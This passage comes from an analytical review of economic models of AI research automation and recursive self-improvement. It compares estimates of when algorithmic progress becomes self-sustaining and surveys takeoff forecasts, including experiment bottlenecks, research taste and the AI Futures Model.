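In the example, agents save $11,600 of human work ($25,100 minus $13,500), whether the whole project costs $50,000 or $5 million. They move the project forward, but once people take over, they pick about 1% of the remaining apples per $1,000 of their time, the same pace as without agents.

Running the same agents again doesn't help much. With a second $13,500, they would pick another 5.8% of the tree, while people would pick 9.8% for the same money. This is why Cunningham and Shetty say two agents are not as good as two people, even when one agent is as good as one person.

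A new model brings another jump. Suppose that after the $50,000 project, a developer releases an agent that works at the same speed but reaches 40% of the tree instead of 30%. It is worth running until it has spent $9,800, and it picks another 7.7% of the original tree, which would have cost $15,400 in human work. More generally, if a laboratory runs each generation of agents to its switching point, the next generation's jump is worth

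ln[(1 − λ_old)/(1 − λ_new)] / r_H

in human spending. For the jumps to stay the same size, each new model has to reach the same fraction of the apples that its predecessor couldn't.

Cunningham and Shetty give two figures for the size of the jump as of March 2026, about a week and around a month of professional work, so the size is a rough guess. On the NanoGPT speedrun, Opus 4.8 started from a program that was already well tuned, and its total gain was worth about three working days at METR's price for human work.

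In most earlier growth models, AI either multiplies the productivity of human researchers or replaces them, and a better AI model permanently raises the rate of progress. In the apple-picking model, progress stays fast only if better AI models keep arriving. Cunningham and Shetty expect total progress to look smooth, because developers release models and update agent software so often that the jumps from individual improvements may be hard to see.

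### Objections to the one-time jump

The model assumes that people search the whole tree at random, including branches that agents have nearly cleared. Real researchers can direct their search and would leave those branches to the agents. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge this and say it isn't clear whether directed search would change their conclusions much.

A simple calculation suggests that agents produce a lasting speedup as well as a jump when people direct their search to the branches agents can't reach, much as in the earlier models where AI makes researchers more productive. Suppose people spread their effort evenly over whatever part of the tree they search. If they search only the top 70%, their rate there rises from 0.01 to about 0.014 (0.01/0.7) per $1,000. At the switching point, they would pick 1% of the original tree for the next $1,000 instead of 0.78%, which is 29% faster,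 and their higher rate on the top branches would last. If agents could reach 90% of the tree, people would search the remaining tenth ten times as fast.

Human discoveries can also create new work for agents. A new optimizer has settings to tune, and a new architecture may make previously rejected ideas useful. In a small example from the speedrun, Fable 5 got a further gain by retesting a rejected idea after the rest of its program had changed. If every two human discoveries expose one improvement that agents can find, each discovery eventually brings 1.5 improvements on average instead of one, which again raises the pace permanently.

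The value of λ probably varies a lot within AI development. Cunningham and Shetty expect it to be low for pretraining, where testing a change at full scale is slow and expensive, and high for prompts and agent software, which agents can test cheaply. An agent could thus exhaust its useful ideas in one part of a laboratory's work while still making rapid progress in another.

### Agents that extend their own reach

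If the apples are improvements to AI itself, picking them makes the next generation of agents taller. Cunningham and Shetty assume that the reach of the next generation is

λ_next = β(a − ā),

where a is the total harvest so far, ā is the harvest needed before agents are useful at all, and β is the extra reach gained per apple.

Suppose agents' reach rises by a small amount δ. They can then pick another f(λ)δ apples, where f(λ) is the density of apples at that height, and the next generation's reach rises by βf(λ)δ. If βf(λ) is 0.8, a gain of one point leads to further gains of 0.8, 0.64 and so on, for a total of five points including the first. If βf(λ) is above 1, say 1.2, each gain is larger than the last, and progress accelerates without any human work.

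That condition applies to a tree where people have not yet picked the higher apples. If they have taken a share h of the apples beyond the agents' reach, each newly reachable part of the tree has 1 − h of its apples left. The formula for the total harvest then gives the condition β(1 − h)f(λ) > 1. If people have picked half the high apples, the original density must be twice as high for agents to sustain their own progress. Acceleration can also start in a dense part of the tree and stop in a sparse one. Cunningham and Shetty call this version of the model a proof of concept and don't estimate β or the density, so it gives no forecast.

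### When progress accelerates on its own

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* replaces the tree with a single quantity, algorithmic efficiency, written A. Its rate of improvement, Ȧ, depends on research effort R, which combines people, experiments and AI. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. Acceleration is self-sustaining if this loop makes progress speed up without growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips.

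The growth rate of A is Ȧ/A, so it rises over time only if a 1% increase in A raises Ȧ by more than 1%. There are two ways a better algorithm affects the search for the next one:

- Directly, by making further improvements easier or harder to find. Let φ be the elasticity of Ȧ with respect to A when research effort is fixed. Most estimates put it below 1, because ideas get harder to find.
- Through AI capability, C. A 1% increase in A raises C by c%, each 1% increase in C raises research effort by b%, and each 1% increase in research effort raises Ȧ by η%.

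The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is therefore φ + ηbc > 1. If φ is below 1, it can be rearranged as

[η/(1 − φ)] × b × c > 1.

Cunningham and colleagues call the first factor the return to research. It can be estimated from history without knowing η or φ separately. If A grows at a steady rate g_A while research effort grows at g_R, Ȧ must also grow at g_A, so g_A = ηg_R + φg_A and therefore η/(1 − φ) = g_A/g_R. They use a threefold annual increase for both algorithmic efficiency and research effort, which gives a return of 1.

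They estimate c, the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks. They define C as e^ECI, so a one-point increase in the index raises ln C by 1. Across models, the index rises by about 6.5 points for each unit of ln(training compute), or 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute. If a better algorithm has the same effect as more training compute, c is also 6.5.

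The middle factor, b, then has to exceed 1/(1 × 6.5) = 0.154, which means each ECI point must raise research effort by about 17% (the paper rounds this to 15%). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would have had to make research at Anthropic about 17% more productive.

The actual response seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI sped up engineering at all. Anthropic staff have since reported a fourfold gain in output. Cunningham and colleagues divide the log of that gain by the 16 points to get (ln 4)/16 = 0.087, or about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken nearly a twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

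### How firm is the 9%?

The fourfold gain is probably too high, as Anthropic itself expects. Staff reported it for Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8, and it measures people's output, which is only one part of research effort. If compute is fixed, Greenblatt's rough exponent of 0.55 for labor implies that a fourfold increase in labor makes research 2.1 times as fast, and the response falls to 0.048 per point.

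But an average over 16 points can also hide a recent increase. If the first eight points added nothing and the last eight produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent response would be (ln 4)/8 = 0.173, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the response has been rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The threshold depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and published estimates vary widely. The table shows the threshold recalculated for the range of estimates listed, with research effort still growing threefold a year.

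| Annual gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Return to research | Threshold per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | Pretraining, small scale | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| 2.5× | Pretraining, frontier scale | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| 3× (used in the paper) | Pretraining | 1.00 | 0.154 |
| 3.5× | All stages of training | 1.14 | 0.135 |
| 10× | All stages of training | 2.10 | 0.073 |

With the tenfold estimate, the 0.087 response would already be enough. But that estimate is the most recent, and research effort may have been growing faster than threefold in the same period, which would lower the return again.

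The first two rows point to another problem. If algorithmic progress is faster at large scale, a better algorithm isn't equivalent to more training compute, and c may not be 6.5. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which new algorithms help only up to the scale that a laboratory's chips can support, and progress on a fixed stock of chips eventually stops. In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say the effect of capability on algorithmic progress is the most uncertain link.

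### Inference's share of the research budget

Surveys are one way to estimate b. Another uses the amount that laboratories spend on running agents. Cunningham and colleagues write the number of effective AI researchers as

N = K × C^γ,

where K is the inference compute used for research and γ measures how much a more capable model is worth compared with more copies of the current one. Doubling K doubles N. If γ is 0.3, one more ECI point multiplies N by e^0.3, so it is worth as much as 35% more inference.

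The effect of N on research effort depends on how much of the work agents do. A laboratory that wants the most research for its money will adjust its spending until the last dollar buys the same amount of research from staff, experiments or agents. If doubling every input doubles research effort, the elasticity with respect to each input then equals its share of spending. When inference takes a share S_K of the research budget, a 1% increase in N raises research effort by S_K per cent. The middle factor is therefore

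b = γ × S_K.

The value of γ comes from the trade between training and inference compute. Suppose a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs 10^m times as much inference to do the same work. Cutting training compute tenfold lowers ln C by 6.5 × ln 10, which divides C^γ by 10^(6.5γ). For N to stay the same, K has to rise by the same factor, so m = 6.5γ and

γ = m/6.5.

Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb was that 10 to 100 times more inference makes up for a tenfold cut in training. That puts m between 1 and 2, and the paper derives its range of 0.15 to 0.3 for γ from this.

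With a return to research of 1, the condition becomes γ × S_K × 6.5 > 1. Since 6.5γ equals m, the share of spending must exceed 1/m. The table below gives this minimum share for several estimates of the trade. These figures are calculated from the paper's values, but the paper does not report them. The last column adds a second loop, explained below.

| Inference that replaces tenfold training | γ | Share of research spending needed | Share needed if research also makes inference cheaper |
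|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 0.31 | 50% | 33% |
| 25-fold | 0.215 | 72% | 42% |
| 14-fold | 0.18 | 87% | 47% |
| 10-fold | 0.15 | 100% | 50% |
| 8-fold | 0.14 | Impossible | 53% |

At the top of the range for γ, inference has to take half of all research spending. At the bottom, it would have to take everything, leaving nothing for staff or experiments, so self-sustaining acceleration is impossible in practice. (With γ rounded down to 0.15, the required share is 103%.)

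The 25-fold and 14-fold rows come from two ways of interpreting Ruiloba Portilla's token counts. But K is measured in compute, and converting the 25-fold figure from tokens to compute gives roughly the eightfold increase in the last row. If the eightfold figure is right, the loop can't sustain itself at any level of spending unless the return to research is above 1. A return of 2.1, from the fastest estimate of algorithmic progress, would cut the shares in the third column by a little more than half.

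### Research that makes inference cheaper

In the model so far, research improves only training algorithms. An appendix to the paper adds research that makes inference more efficient, so the same chips can run more agents. The last column of the table assumes this research also has a return of 1 and uses the same mix of staff, experiments and agents.

In that case, a sustained 1% increase in research effort eventually makes training algorithms 1% better, which increases the number of effective researchers by m%, and makes inference 1% more efficient, which adds another 1%. Research effort then rises by (1 + m) × S_K per cent, and the loop sustains itself if this exceeds 1%. The required share falls to 1/(1 + m), which is between a third and a half over the paper's range for γ.

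Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless think the inference loop is currently weak, because METR's speedrun agents stopped improving after spending a few thousand dollars each. Cheaper inference doesn't help if more inference no longer produces better algorithms. They conclude that if extra inference had no effect, only the loop through better models would remain.

But that loop would also disappear if N = K × C^γ. Under this formula, a better model is equivalent to more copies of the old one, so if extra copies don't help, a better model doesn't either. The loop remains only if a better model can do something that no number of old copies could, as happens in the apple-picking model when λ rises.

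### Why a small share can be misleading

Nobody outside the labs knows S_K, and OpenAI has published only how fast a similar share grew. Cunningham and colleagues guess that research spending on inference is still small compared with spending on staff and experiments. If S_K were 10%, b would be at most 0.03, a fifth of the threshold.

This is hard to reconcile with the survey estimate. For b to be 0.087, inference would have to make up between 28% and 56% of research spending. Either the share is already that large, or the fourfold gain is greatly exaggerated, or better models help research in ways that γS_K doesn't include.

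Cunningham (2026) argues in *Expenditure on Agents* that the share of money spent on agents will be a poor guide to their value. Suppose agents produce research worth V when a laboratory spends E on them. The laboratory stops when the next dollar produces one dollar of value. At that point dV/dE = 1, so the elasticity of V with respect to E is E/V. If returns diminish steeply, this elasticity is low, so agents can be very valuable even though the laboratory spends little on them.

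In the apple-picking example, the agents cost $13,500 and did work worth $25,100, a cost-to-value ratio of 0.54. If they were ten times faster for the same money, the switching budget would fall by nearly three-quarters, to $3,700, and the value of their work would rise by 38%, to $34,700, for a ratio of 0.11.

Doubling the $3,700 would then buy extra work worth only about $1,000, but a new model that could reach 40% of the tree instead of 30% would be worth $15,400. A low share of spending implies that more of the same inference adds little, but b measures the response to a better model, which can be large even when the share is low.

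For the share to equal the elasticity, the laboratory must also have settled on its preferred mix of inputs. OpenAI's spending on agents rose so fast in 2026 that its mix was clearly still changing. Until spending reaches its best level, the share reflects what the laboratory believes agents are worth, which may be wrong.

### A second channel through experiments

In the K × C^γ formula, better AI helps only by making inference more productive. *TasteVal* adds another route, in which AI with better research taste gets more from each hour of experiment compute. Since the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025, the compute multiplier on its problems has doubled every 4.6 ECI points. That adds ln 2/4.6 = 0.151 per point to the productivity of any experiments that AI directs. If experiments take a share S_E of research spending and AI directs all of them, the middle factor becomes

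b = γS_K + 0.151S_E.

The table works this out for a few ways of dividing a research budget. The threshold is still 0.154.

| People | Experiments | Inference | b if γ = 0.15 | b if γ = 0.215 | b if γ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 0.150 | 0.183 | 0.225 |
| 0% | 80% | 20% | 0.151 | 0.164 | 0.181 |
| 33% | 20% | 47% | 0.100 | 0.130 | 0.170 |
| 33% | 40% | 27% | 0.100 | 0.118 | 0.140 |

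In a fully automated laboratory, experiments alone bring b almost to the threshold, and a small amount of inference makes up the difference if it is valuable enough. *TasteVal* therefore finds self-sustaining progress for almost any split between experiments and inference when γ is above about 0.21. In the calculation without this channel, self-sustaining progress required spending half to all of the research budget on inference.

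If people still take a third of the budget, acceleration is possible only in the upper half of the range for γ, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up around a third of the cost of training models, and most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on experiments. If two-thirds of the budget went on experiments and AI directed all of them, b would be about 0.10.

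This dependence on full automation comes partly from the formula's assumption that a better model doesn't make staff more productive, although the survey behind the 9% estimate was about that kind of gain. If AI does make the remaining researchers more productive, a laboratory could cross the threshold before automating everything.

Other assumptions make the result look too strong. General benchmarks may already measure some of the judgment used to design experiments, in which case adding 0.151 to γ counts it twice. The result also assumes that the *TasteVal* rate holds for the large, parallel and often noisy experiments of a frontier laboratory. Even on the benchmark, the 95% interval for the doubling runs from 3.1 to 8.8 ECI points, so the contribution per point could be from 0.079 to 0.224. At 0.079, an automated laboratory that split its budget evenly would need γ above 0.23 to cross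 the threshold. At 0.224, it could cross the threshold even if γ were zero, provided it spent more than 69% of its budget on experiments. Before December 2025, the contribution was only 0.044 per point.

### What happens above the threshold

Growth can accelerate gradually even after crossing the threshold. If a 1% improvement in algorithms raises Ȧ by 1.1% in total, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^0.1. A tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency then raises the growth rate by 26%. At the threefold annual pace used in the paper, that gain would take about two years.

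If the total elasticity stayed above 1 forever, A would reach infinity in a finite time, which is physically impossible. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that this prediction depends heavily on the form of the equation. With Ȧ = A log A, for example, A grows faster than exponentially but stays finite at every date. The usual equations also leave out the generation time, which is how long one trip around the loop takes. New algorithms help research only after a laboratory has used them to build a new model and deployed it. If that always takes some minimum time, even very large gains per generation can't make A infinite in a finite time.

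Better AI speeds up research even below the threshold, but keeping up the pace at that stage requires more people or chips. Laboratories have been adding both, partly with money from investors and customers drawn by the improving models. The paper treats this as a separate economic loop, which could produce acceleration even when the loop through algorithms is too weak to do so.

An acceleration can also fade, because the elasticities change as research advances. Suppose the compute needed to train a model is the sum of two equal parts, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part ten times as efficient cuts the total by 45%, and no improvement to it can cut the total by more than half. Similarly, a kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations growth spurts, and expect them where results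 are easy to check, such as in making inference more efficient.

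## Takeoff forecasts: copies, experiment limits and taste

AI progress could still be slow even if it passes the threshold for accelerating on its own. Forecasts of "takeoff", a period of very rapid AI progress, try to estimate how fast that progress would be. They usually start from when AI can do every part of AI research, because from then on a laboratory's inference compute can do the work of a research staff.

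Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth set out the basic argument in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They hold the number of chips fixed and ask whether better software alone could keep speeding up AI progress, which they call a software intelligence explosion.

### From chips to researchers

Training a frontier model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so the chips that trained it can then run many copies. In 2025, Davidson and Eth estimated that they could run hundreds of thousands, each producing about ten words a second, and expected that number to reach many millions within a few years.

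Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, imagine a laboratory whose chips perform 10²¹ operations a second. They estimate that a human brain performs 10¹⁵. If an AI could match a human expert at that rate, the laboratory could run the equivalent of a million people. For a laboratory with 1,000 researchers, that is roughly 30 copies of each, thinking 30 times as fast.

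The conversion could greatly overstate how much work the AI copies would do. The first AI able to do all the work might need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thinking. In that case, as Davidson and Eth point out, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

The next step is an equation for how research effort improves software. Davidson and Houlden use

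Ṡ = a × R^λ × S^(1−β), where R = L^α × C^(1−α).

S is the level of AI software, measured so that doubling it is worth as much as running twice as many copies. Ṡ is its rate of improvement, L is the thinking that AI researchers do, C is experiment compute and a is a constant. The other three letters are the parameters that matter:

- α is the weight of thinking relative to experiments. Their middle value is 0.5.
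- λ is the penalty for working in parallel, since researchers who work side by side often duplicate each other's efforts. (It has nothing to do with λ in the apple-picking model.) A value of 1 means no penalty. They use 0.6 and know of no good evidence for it.
- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At 0.25, each doubling of software slows its growth by 16% if research effort stays the same.

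With experiment compute fixed, running ten times as many copies multiplies the pace of progress by 10^(αλ). The table compares a λ of 0.6 with a λ of 0.3, which matches the bottom of their range.

| Change | Pace if λ = 0.6 | Pace if λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many copies | 2.0× | 1.4× |
| 100 times as many copies | 4.0× | 2.0× |
| Same copies, thinking 10 times as fast | 3.2× | 3.2× |

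The last row assumes that the penalty doesn't apply to faster thinking, as Davidson and Houlden do when they estimate the first jump in speed. Having 30 times as many copies multiplies the pace by 30^0.3 = 2.8, and thinking 30 times as fast multiplies it by 30^0.5 = 5.5, for a combined factor of 15. If λ were 0.3, the combined factor would be 9. Estimates based on surveys of AI researchers range from 10 to 28. Davidson and Houlden settle on a median of 8 and a range of 2 to 32, partly because earlier AI systems will already have found many of the easy improvements.

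### Whether each doubling comes sooner

After that jump, progress can speed up further or fade. Davidson and Eth illustrate this with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips run two researchers. If the next doublings take 6 papers and then 18, they last 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress fades. If they take 3 papers and then 4.5, they last 1.5 months and just over one month, and all the shrinking intervals together add up to eight months. Progress speeds up only if each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the last.

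They summarize this in one number, r, which is how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. In the equation, r = αλ/β, and the middle values give 1.2. The condition r > 1 is the same as φ + ηbc > 1 in the previous section, with φ = 1 − β, η = λ and bc = α.

Davidson and Houlden reach 1.2 by starting from a measured value and adjusting it five times.

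| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Growth in training efficiency and researchers in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Add improvements made after pretraining | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines to develop algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Ideas get harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

Only the first number is estimated directly from data on research inputs and results, and some of the adjustments are little more than guesses. The final range is 0.4 to 3.6, so we can't tell from the calculation whether progress would accelerate.

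At the middle values, the acceleration is also very weak. Each doubling of software takes 2^(β − αλ) = 0.97 times as long as the one before. Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits, which they place about 44 doublings away. r drops below 1 after seven or eight doublings, when progress is only about 16% faster than just after the first jump. Most of the speed in this central case therefore comes from the first jump, which depends on how much research a large increase in thinking produces.

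Across their full range of assumptions, they estimate a roughly 60% chance of more than three years' worth of AI progress in one year, and a 20% chance of more than ten years' worth. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

### When experiments set the pace

The formula L^α × C^(1−α) assumes that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments. Whether that is true depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a laboratory that wants the same research at the lowest cost uses σ% more compute per researcher. A more general formula for research effort is

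R = [αL^ρ + (1 − α)C^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Setting σ = 1 gives the original formula. The next table shows how R changes when only thinking grows, with α = 0.5 and both inputs starting at 1.

| Growth in thinking | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100× | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000× | 1.998 | 32 | 266 |

With σ at 0.5, no amount of thinking can more than double research effort, because the laboratory runs out of experiments to learn from. The ceiling rises steeply as σ approaches 1, reaching 16 times the starting level at 0.8 and 512 times at 0.9.

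Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this means for an explosion. If σ is below 1, progress accelerates indefinitely only if φ is above 1, meaning that ideas get easier to find, which they consider fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, φ + λ has to exceed 1. Davidson and Houlden's middle values give a φ of 0.75 and a φ + λ of 1.35, so the explosion happens if σ is above 1 but not if it is below 1.

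They then estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The resulting estimate of σ was 2.58, so thinking and compute look like good substitutes.

The second estimate counts experiments instead of computation. Experiments near the size of frontier models take more compute as those models grow, and their price rose faster than wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that researchers' thinking could not replace them. The estimate of σ is −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

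The data are too weak to choose between these results. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute at most companies, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. The second estimate holds training compute constant, so under that assumption research compute can't vary either. The estimate then depends entirely on how headcount moved with relative prices, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. But if the first method were right, accounting for training compute should not have changed the result so much.

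Better software may also loosen the limit. As Davidson and Eth note, an algorithm that halves the compute needed to train a model also halves the compute needed for many experiments. If software reduces the compute needed for thinking and for experiments at the same rate, R grows as fast as software for any σ, and the condition for an explosion becomes φ + λ > 1 even when σ is below 1. This doesn't hold if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the latest model, because a laboratory that uses the saved compute to train larger models can't run any more such experiments than before.

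Takeoff forecasts depend heavily on how well small experiments predict large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from runs with less than a thousandth of its compute, and the Muon optimizer spread from the NanoGPT speedrun to very large models. But some algorithms probably help only at a scale that small experiments don't reach.

### The slow-company argument

Greenblatt and the forecaster Eli Lifland consider the reverse case, a company with less thinking. They compare three companies that each use 10 million H100-years of compute in total. Davidson and Houlden include this argument in their case for a large first jump.

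| | Slow company | Normal company | Automated company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Median at a frontier laboratory | Mixed | World's best |
| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

In the automated company, AI researchers who think 50 times as fast as people work for a year. Greenblatt expects the normal company to need at most a tenth of its year to match everything the slow company achieves. The step from normal to automated is at least as large as the step from slow to normal, so it should speed up progress at least tenfold. Greenblatt's best guess is about twentyfold. Anyone who expects a much smaller speedup has to explain why adding researchers would change the pace of progress so much less than removing them.

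A low σ is one possible explanation. With σ at 0.5 in the formula above, a tenfold cut in thinking divides research effort by 5.5, while a tenfold increase multiplies it by only 1.8. Greenblatt replies that this explanation would require today's laboratories to be near the point where thinking stops being scarce. That would be a coincidence, since the compute available to researchers has grown more than ten-millionfold since 2012.

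But that growth was gradual, so research methods had time to adapt. The slow company has 625,000 H100s for each researcher and a week to use them, but its methods were designed for a different balance of staff, compute and time. A company that had always worked that way would have developed faster training runs and more automated testing. It would then lag less, and the same comparison would imply a smaller speedup from automation.

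Another objection is that research groups may duplicate each other's work, so 1,000 of them might find the same 20 insights 50 times over. With a harsh duplication penalty (λ = 0.4), 50 times as many researchers are equivalent to only about five times as much thinking. However, the penalty doesn't apply to the 50-fold increase in thinking speed.

Davidson and Houlden also cite interviews in which AI researchers guessed they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute for experiments. With α at 0.5 and λ at 0.6, the formula gives a slowdown of 64% if σ is 0.5, 50% if it is 1 and 40% if it is 2. Taken at face value, the guess fits good substitution best, but other values of α and λ would change the match.

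### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

Davidson and Eth treat a more capable AI as equivalent to some number of copies of a weaker one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that no number of first-year computer science students could replace one outstanding AI researcher. The paper instead divides research into many tasks. Efficiency is how much work a unit of inference compute does on the tasks AI can perform, and capability is the share of all tasks that AI can perform.

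An explosion then needs AI's capability and efficiency both to improve quickly. At the paper's central value of 0.61 for the elasticity of substitution between tasks, if AI can do half the tasks, even unlimited copies can't raise research output more than about sixfold, because people still have to do the rest. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the ceiling is about 370 times the human level. But the laboratory needs enough chips to run the AI researchers that would bring it near that ceiling, so greater capability also stops helping eventually unless efficiency improves.

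Tadepalli measures each kind of progress against the growth in research staff, and each ratio must exceed 1:

- Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and staff at leading laboratories about 2.4-fold. The ratio of their logarithms is 0.92/0.86 = 1.07.
- The share of tasks that only people can do is harder to observe. The paper infers it from METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time. Given the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. After removing the part of the trend due to more training compute, the ratio is 3.45.

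Both conditions hold at these values, but the efficiency condition only barely does. When the inputs vary over their plausible ranges, an explosion occurs in 49% of simulations. Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of simulations, and knowing its true growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

That growth rate comes mainly from Gundlach and colleagues' work on the falling price of achieving a fixed GPQA Diamond score. Their estimate alone would raise the efficiency ratio to 1.36. The paper combines it with three slower estimates based on training, partly because the GPQA estimate covers only a few models over a short period.

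The 49% figure doesn't account for experiment compute. If research also needs experiments that thinking can't replace, both conditions could hold without an explosion. Capability and efficiency are also harder to separate than the model assumes. In AISI's tests, AI models completed longer hacking tasks when they had more tokens, so cheaper inference can make new tasks possible as well as allow more copies to run.

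### Coding, experiments and taste

The AI Futures Model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025), treats coding and research taste as separate skills. In the model, coding labor determines how quickly a project can set up experiments, experiment compute limits how many it can run, and research taste determines how much progress it gets from each one.

The model has three stages. In the first, AI learns to do all of a laboratory's coding. The forecast for this stage is based on extending the trend in METR's time horizon and on a guess about how long the horizon must be before AI can replace every programmer. In the second, AI reaches the research taste of the best human researcher. In the third, it improves itself until it reaches superintelligence or runs into limits. Superintelligence here means that, on nearly all cognitive tasks, AI's lead over the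 best humans is twice their lead over the median professional.

Once AI does all the coding, further improvements in coding help less and less because experiment compute becomes the bottleneck. The fastest takeoffs therefore usually need a "taste-only singularity", in which better taste alone makes each doubling of capability quicker than the last. This happens if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find.

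Suppose every 6-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) takes twice as much research effort as the one before. If taste doubles every 8 points, it rises 1.68-fold over 6 points, so each gain takes 2/1.68 = 1.19 times as long as the one before. If taste doubles every 4.6 points, it rises 2.47-fold, and each gain takes 0.81 times as long.

The slower rate comes from the parameters that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo chose in August 2026, and the faster one is the recent trend on *TasteVal*. The benchmark's developers ran 10,000 simulations of the model with the faster rate.

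| Result | Kokotajlo's taste parameter | *TasteVal*'s trend |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median date of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

The new figures assume that taste improves as quickly in a frontier laboratory as on the benchmark, that skill at choosing problems keeps pace, and that the trend since GPT-5.2 continues for the whole period. They also assume that all of Kokotajlo's other parameters are right. The developers call the results naive extrapolations, not forecasts.

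The measured rate is also uncertain, so taste may be improving slightly more slowly than Kokotajlo assumed. Taste improved much more slowly before GPT-5.2, and if the recent rate is a temporary burst, the chance of a taste-only singularity could fall below the original 51%.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, also slightly shortened the baseline timelines. In November, the AI Futures Project (2026), which maintains the model, published another update whose title says that the intelligence explosion will probably happen in 2027.

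Changing the model can shift a forecast as much as new data can. The December 2025 version made the median date for full coding automation three to five years later, mainly because it modeled AI's effect on research speed differently. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 8 parameters instead of 33. It reaches more than 99% automation of AI research in late 2032, assuming that compute and algorithms keep improving at current rates. Most of its simulations have 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035, even without full coding automation or superhuman taste.

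### What score curves could measure

Forecasters chose many of these parameters by judgment, but experiments on agents could measure some of them, such as the penalty for working in parallel. AIRA2's results on Kaggle contests suggest that this penalty can be small, since several workers do better than one long run on the fitted curve. But each worker had its own GPU, so adding workers also added experiments. A better test would vary the number of agents that share a fixed set of GPUs.

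*TasteVal*'s test of extra thinking gives a rough value for α, the weight of thinking in L^α × C^(1−α), where L is the amount of thinking and C is GPU time. In the Super-Think runs, API spending rose by about 86% and the model needed 1/1.38 = 0.72 times as much GPU time to reach a given score. If API spending is proportional to GPU time within a run, reaching that score took 1.86/1.38 = 1.35 times as much thinking. The formula gives the same result with and without the extra thinking if α is about 0.52.

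That is almost the same as Davidson and Houlden's 0.5, but the match is probably a coincidence. The 95% interval for the 1.38 includes no gain, and API spending also pays for the agent that writes the code. Estimating σ would require runs at several levels of thinking and several GPU budgets, to test whether extra thinking still helps when experiments are very scarce.

| Model | Parameter | Score curve that could inform it | What remains judgment |
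|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Eth; Davidson and Houlden | Human work per unit of inference; λ; α | Agent and human scores at equal cost; number of agents varied with GPUs fixed; thinking varied with GPUs fixed | Adjustments to r; distance to the limits of software |
| Whitfill and Wu | σ | Scores over a grid of thinking and GPU budgets | How large an experiment must be to predict results at the frontier |
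| Tadepalli | Efficiency growth; growth of the time horizon | Cost of a fixed research score over time; task length reached at each token budget | Substitution between tasks; whether task length predicts automation |
| AI Futures Model | Growth of taste; value of more coding labor | GPU-hours needed for a fixed score; coding labor varied with GPUs fixed | Time horizon for full coding automation; skill at choosing problems; taste beyond the human range |

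The last entry in the table matters most for forecasts of superintelligence. The AI Futures Model assumes that taste grows exponentially with the number of standard deviations above the median researcher. If three standard deviations make a researcher's experiments 3.7 times as valuable, nine would make them about 50 times as valuable. No human data can test that figure, because nobody is nine standard deviations above the median.
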